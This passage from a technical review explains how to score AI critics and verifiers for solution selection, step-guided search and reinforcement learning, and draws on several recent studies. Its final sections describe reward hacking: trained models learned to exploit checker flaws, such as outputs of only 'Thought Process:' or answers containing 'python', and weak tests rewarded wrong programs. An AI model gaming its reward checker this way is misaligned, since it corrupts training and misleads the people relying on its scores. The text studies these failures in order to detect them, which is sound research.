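In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of a problem's difficulty from that of the answering model's ability. They had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge samples of one another's answers. Difficulty mainly affected correct recall, which rose steadily as problems became easier, while error recall showed no consistent trend. The answering model's ability mainly affected error recall. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions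 by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the first result to critics making mistakes when they solve the problem themselves. Nusrat suspected the same of some critics in medical physics. An AI judge found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false alarms on a group of hard problems. But the study labeled solutions by their final answers, so some of the remaining false alarms may be objections to real flaws in solutions that still reached the right answer. ProcessBench suggests that such solutions are more common on hard problems.

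For the second result, they found that weaker models more often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tend to build a consistent argument on an early error. Errors in the answer keys could produce a similar pattern, because they account for a larger share of a strong author's apparent mistakes. Suppose faulty keys mark three right answers as wrong for each author. Those three would be 7% of the "wrong" answers for an author with 40 real mistakes, but half for an author with only three. A critic with a true error recall of 68% and a correct recall of 95% would then have a measured error recall of about 64% on the first author and 37% on the second. For the measured error recall to fall to 17%, about four in five of the stronger author's "wrong" answers would have to be right. That seems too many for Qwen3-32B, so most of the drop is probably real.

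In Hard2Verify, where experts labeled every step, critics' results also varied with which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.09% of those in GPT-5's, so its false alarm rate was about twice as high on GPT-5's work. When GPT-5 was the critic, the share of correct steps it accepted varied less between authors. All three critics that Pandit and colleagues compared found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three authors.

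Gemini 2.5 Pro also had its lowest error recall on its own solutions, which may mean that it is more lenient toward its own work. But GPT-5 caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions too, which suggests that Gemini's mistakes were harder to see. GPT-5's correct steps may have drawn more objections because they belong to harder arguments, or because some contain flaws that the annotators missed.

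Physicians call this problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the population, and *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons: most tests divide a continuous measurement at a threshold, and a disease can be more severe in one population than in another. The paper traces the contrary view to early work by Ledley and Lusted. A test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016).

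Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among critics. When stronger solvers wrote the solutions, error recall fell sharply and correct recall rose slightly. Stronger solvers make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are harder to find, so the error share and error recall tend to fall together.

This matters when an evaluator uses published rates to predict how a critic will perform elsewhere. Suppose 10% of the solutions are wrong and the critic accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it catches 68% of errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did on the weaker author's work, 60% of the solutions it flags would be wrong. If it catches 17%, as Qwen2.5-72B did on the stronger author's work, only 27% would be. Adjusting for the share of wrong solutions is therefore not enough. The evaluator should measure both rates on problems of similar difficulty, using solutions from the same model whose work the critic will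 check.

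## Which score predicts how useful a checker is

Developers use critics to choose among solutions, guide a search, or give rewards during training, so a good score should rank critics by how much they improve the result. The arithmetic mean of the two rates comes close when critics are used to compare how often models err. It ranks critics in the same order as Youden's J, which is the fraction of a real difference in error rates that appears as a difference in how often the critic flags each model's solutions. The other uses depend on a critic's mistakes in different ways.

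### Choosing among candidate solutions

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the system submits the one with the highest critic score. The system doesn't use the critic's threshold for accepting a solution, so a threshold that is far too strict or too lenient does no harm as long as correct solutions score higher than wrong ones to the same problem.

The two rates can be misleading here because they usually pool solutions to many problems. Suppose a test contains an easy problem with 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, and a hard one with 10 correct and 90 wrong. A critic that accepts everything on the easy problem and rejects everything on the hard one has 90% error recall and 90% correct recall, but it can't help choose between solutions to either problem. Conversely, a critic that scores every solution above its threshold has a balanced F1 of zero, but it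 may still rank the correct solutions first.

Real critics have a milder version of this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied a critic of code changes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The critic tended to give higher scores on easier tasks. A correct change outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the pair could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when both came from the same task, which is the only comparison that matters for best-of-N selection.

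Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how a critic's quality determines best-of-N accuracy on a single problem. They use the critic's ROC curve, which plots correct recall against the miss rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a solution is correct. With two candidates,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi) \times \text{AUC}.$$

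The first term covers the case where both solutions are correct, and the second covers the case where only one is. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one. If a critic only accepts or rejects, and the system breaks ties at random, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is the arithmetic mean of the two rates. So for two candidates, this mean is exactly the right score, as long as the evaluator measures it within each problem.

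With more candidates, the accuracy depends on the whole curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - N(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \big[(1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1}\,dF,$$

where $F$ is the miss rate and $T(F)$ the correct recall at that point on the curve. The integral adds up the ways in which a wrong solution can win. One of the N candidates has to be wrong, and the other $N-1$ all have to score lower, which is what the expression in brackets measures.

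As N grows, only the solutions with the very highest scores still matter. If correct recall rises $r$ times as fast as the miss rate at the strict end of the curve, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

For a critic that only accepts or rejects, $r$ is its correct recall divided by its miss rate, and the limit is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Consider a strict critic with an error recall of 98% and a correct recall of 62%, and an even critic with 80% on both. Their arithmetic means are equal, and the even critic has the higher balanced F1, 80 against 76. If 20% of the solutions are correct, the formulas give these results:

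| Candidates | Accuracy with the strict critic | Accuracy with the even critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 41% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |
| No limit | 89% | 50% |

The harmonic mean ranks these critics in the wrong order when there are more than two candidate solutions to choose from. Half of the solutions the even critic accepts are wrong, no matter how many candidates there are.

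The table assumes that the system always submits something. If it gives up when the critic rejects every candidate, Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct solution applies:

$$\text{precision of acceptance} \times \left(1-(1-\text{share accepted})^N\right).$$

By this formula, the even critic does better with up to three candidates, because the strict critic more often rejects all of them. Correct recall matters more than error recall when there are few candidates, but less when there are many.

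Results with a few candidates are therefore a poor guide to results with many. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the curve, results with few candidates are compatible with anything from complete failure to perfect accuracy with more. They also tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the solver and larger Qwen3 models as critics, which scored each answer from 0 to 10. On GSM8K, critics with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few candidates and differed only with more.

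Rejection sampling submits the first solution that the critic accepts, so it needs a threshold. Its accuracy is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In the example, accuracy is 89% for the strict critic, which needs about seven attempts on average, and 50% for the even one, which needs about three. Dorner and colleagues showed that for ROC curves of the usual shape, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, because it stops once it has found a good solution. The advantage disappears as the number of attempts grows.

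These formulas assume that a critic judges each attempt independently. In practice, the same convincing mistake can fool many critics. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges to a majority vote can then make matters worse, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This condition held on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

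A critic also can't choose a correct solution if the solver hasn't produced one. An old Llama model in the same study solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them, but the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise concludes that the ROC curve and the solver's coverage together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

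Chen and colleagues provide a small test of whether benchmark scores predict this kind of selection. They scored two process reward models on steps from ProcessBench, then compared how well each helped three solvers by ranking finished solutions. Math-Shepherd had an arithmetic mean of 62.1 on the steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K had 69.7. On two problem sets, MATH500 and AIME 2024, the higher-scoring model did better in four of the six comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one.

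The exception was the solver DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which got 87.7% of the MATH500 problems right without a critic, 87.0% with Math-Shepherd and 84.2% with the higher-scoring reward model. This solver writes long solutions, while both reward models learned from short ones. Two reward models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a benchmark score only roughly predicts how well a reward model selects solutions, and may not predict it at all for solutions in a different style.

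The arithmetic mean within problems is a good guide when there are two or three candidates. When there are many, neither mean is a good guide, and a developer should check how often wrong solutions get the critic's highest scores. If only the two rates are available, the most useful figure is the ratio of correct recall to the miss rate.

### Guiding a search step by step

A critic can also intervene while a solution is still being written. Chen and colleagues had their self-play critic, SPC, check each step as the solver produced it. If SPC rejected a step, the solver tried again, up to five times, before moving on. In some runs, they also took a majority vote over five complete searches. They compared the results with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the stronger of the two reward models above:

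| Solver and test | No critic | Reward model | SPC | Reward model with vote | SPC with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 47.0% | 54.6% | 54.5% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 78.0% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 87.7% | 84.2% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
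| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 53.8% | 63.3% | 52.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

With voting, SPC was ahead in five rows and tied in the sixth, but the leads are small. On MATH500 they range from 3 to 12 problems out of 500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead of 23.3% over 16.7% is two problems, and the lead with Llama is one problem.

Without voting, SPC and the reward model were almost level on MATH500 for the first two solvers. On AIME 2024 with the R1 solver, the reward model was ahead by almost 11 points, and SPC did slightly worse than no critic. SPC had only one large lead without voting, on MATH500 with the R1 solver, where the reward model had lowered accuracy.

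SPC had higher benchmark scores than the reward model, but the experiment can't show that those scores caused its leads, because the two critics were used with different search methods. The reward model ranked finished solutions, while SPC made the solver rewrite individual steps.

A simplified calculation shows which score ought to matter for this kind of search. Suppose a solver gets each step right 95% of the time and a solution has ten steps. Without a critic, about 60% of solutions would contain no error. Now suppose a critic checks every step, the solver makes up to five attempts, and the search keeps the last one if the critic rejects them all. With the rates that Chen and colleagues measured on PRM800K, and independent attempts, the results would be:

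| Critic | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Balanced F1 | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 81.4% | 36.6% | 59.0 | 50.5 | 74% |
| SPC before self-play | 74.2% | 67.8% | 71.0 | 70.8 | 82% |
| SPC after one round | 86.1% | 59.4% | 72.8 | 70.3 | 87% |
| SPC after two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.8 | 75.8 | 85% |

SPC after one round of self-play would produce the most correct solutions, although both means rank it below the version after two rounds. When most steps are right and retrying a step takes little computation, a false alarm does little harm, but a miss can ruin the solution. The version after one round would need about 1.7 attempts per step, compared with 1.4 for the version after two.

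Error recall alone can also mislead. Prompted Qwen2.5-32B catches more errors than SPC after two rounds, but it rejects so many correct steps that it would turn down all five attempts at about 11% of steps, and the search would have to keep a rejected one. Among critics with a correct recall of at least about half, error recall seems to be the best predictor of how useful a critic is in this kind of search. The harmonic mean is useful mainly for ruling out critics like prompted Qwen2.5-32B.

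Real searches are harder, because a solver that misunderstands a problem will probably repeat its mistake. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that apparently harmless errors in a step checker can make standard methods of guided generation fail badly. A developer should therefore test a critic in the search itself before relying on either rate.

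### Rewards with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether a faulty checker only slows reinforcement learning or can reverse it. They analysed GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. On average, a correct answer earns the checker's correct recall, and a wrong answer earns its miss rate. The difference between the two is J. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is $J/\sigma$. If $p$ is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, its rate of change during training is

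$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If it is zero, the rewards don't push the model either way, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. More noise makes learning slower, but as long as J stays positive, the model ends up in the same place.

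Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The equation assumes that the model already solves the problem occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. It also leaves out clipping, which limits the size of each update, and penalties for drifting from the original model, both of which are common in training. The most important assumption is that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, so every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of being accepted.

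Where these assumptions hold, the harmonic mean is the wrong score. Consider a checker that rejects every wrong answer but accepts only 30% of correct ones, and another that accepts every correct answer but also 70% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.3, so both would improve the model. But each has a balanced F1 of 46, which is lower than the 50 for a coin flip, even though a coin flip would not improve the model.

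However, the speed of learning also depends on $\sigma$, which varies with the two rates. When 80% of the model's answers are wrong, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.3 for the first checker and 0.7 for the second, so the model would learn almost twice as fast from the first, which never rewards a wrong answer. When only 20% are wrong, the order reverses. Gupta and Joshi report a result from the same experiments that fits this. At a J of 0.3, training with mostly false alarms reached a score of 16.0 and training with mostly misses reached 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The model was still failing most tasks, and the equation predicts that misses do more harm in that case.

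### A sweep of noise rates

In a larger set of experiments, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from a set called MBPP. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. To add noise, they picked a random fraction of the groups and reversed every test result in them, which makes misses and false alarms equally common. The table gives the average score on 90 validation problems late in training, measured with correct test results:

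| Groups reversed | J | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The results fit the equation reasonably well. Learning continued despite heavy noise, slowed when J was small, and failed on average when J was zero. The confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of almost three points, so the study doesn't establish a safe level of noise.

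A second experiment seems to contradict the equation. The researchers varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations. When both rates were 50%, J was zero, yet the model's best validation score was 0.781, up from 0.487 before training.

The reward still contained useful information. A response without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of 0.25, which the noise never changed. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the model could raise its score by learning to finish its answers in the right format, even if it learned nothing about correctness from the test results. It is unclear from the available records how much of the improvement came from formatting.

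The noise in this experiment also worked differently. One random decision determined whether all passed tests in a group became failures, and another whether all failed tests became passes. When only one of these happened, every properly formatted answer in the group got the same reward. With both rates at 50%, this happened in half of the groups, so rewards within those groups differed only by the format penalty.

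Finally, the 0.781 figure averages the peak scores from two records of runs with the same random seed, so it wouldn't show a later decline. In the first experiment, the four runs with 50% noise had an average peak of 0.599 but a late average of only 0.355, with very large differences between runs. One run in the grid stopped early, but it belongs to a neighboring combination, with 40% false alarms and 50% misses. The 0.781 result shows that a model can improve when J is zero if some other part of the reward is reliable, but it isn't good evidence against the equation.

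The grid also can't show whether misses or false alarms do more harm, because the way the noise worked means that swapping the two rates barely changes the learning signal. The peak was 0.896 with 50% false alarms and 5% misses, and 0.878 with the rates reversed, but that difference is probably due to chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for the advice to prioritize precision, but the study's revised version doesn't support that advice.

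The study also found that the same error rate can have different effects. At 10% noise, where J is 0.8, reversing the results of whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, while reversing those of individual responses gave 0.864. Whole-group noise either preserves or reverses the entire ranking within a group, while response-level noise scrambles it. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs, but they suggest that even for random errors, J predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts the final score.

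### Errors that a model can repeat

Real checkers repeat their mistakes. A weak set of tests accepts a particular wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error doesn't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how this affects training.

Five training runs rewarded a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for passing the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. Five otherwise identical runs used a separate set of about a hundred tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance.

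The average effect was small, but the problem was concentrated in some of the tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 solutions per task to find where the original tests let bad programs through. On the 77 tasks where this happened, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks.

Problems with the stricter tests caused some of those failures. In an exploratory audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, Zhang classified 47.6% as genuinely wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. Two other small models gave similarly large shares.

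In this experiment, the model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewards going to bad programs didn't clearly grow, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. But the runs were short and the models were small. On new problems where the original tests were weak, the first model did 1.6 points worse with the original tests than with the stricter ones. This result was also exploratory and didn't clearly replicate in the other two models.

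An average J or balanced accuracy over all 250 tasks would hide this concentration, so a developer should calculate the rates for each task or type of task and fix the tests where the rates are worst.

How far model-based checkers lean toward accepting varies widely. Gupta and Joshi collected these figures, from which J follows:

| Checker | Misses | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
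| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM leans strongly toward rejecting, so a developer can't assume that a model-based checker is too lenient. But the researchers tested it on corrupted versions of correct answers, and these errors may have been easy to spot. Judges that apply grading rubrics mostly err toward accepting. For example, one weak judge had 19.8% misses and 4.4% false alarms on science rubrics.

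All three checkers in the table have a positive J, so the equation predicts that a model would improve with any of them. That prediction can fail if the model finds an answer that the checker nearly always accepts. The older model Llama-3-70B accepted meaningless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the model's outputs eventually contained only the words "Thought Process:".

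The outcome depends on whether the model can find and repeat a trick that fools the checker. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model did not exploit another flaw that worked only half the time. A test set of ordinary solutions might contain neither trigger, so the checker's measured rates could be excellent in both cases.

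Higher measured accuracy also doesn't guarantee much better training. Gupta and Joshi mention a trained checker, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points. Plesner and colleagues tested two AI judges that both accepted more than 90% of correct test results. Training reached a peak score of 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one. The smaller judge had lower precision, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the model's real score fell. Precision may not fully explain the difference, because there was only one run per judge and each judge was assessed on a different model's outputs.

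For reinforcement learning, the arithmetic mean is the best single score if errors are random, because it shows whether J is positive. If a model can learn to trigger the errors, no average of the two rates is enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring misses and false alarms separately on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and testing model-based checkers on outputs designed to fool them. If the reward rises while an independent checker's score stays flat or falls, that is a clear reason to stop the run.
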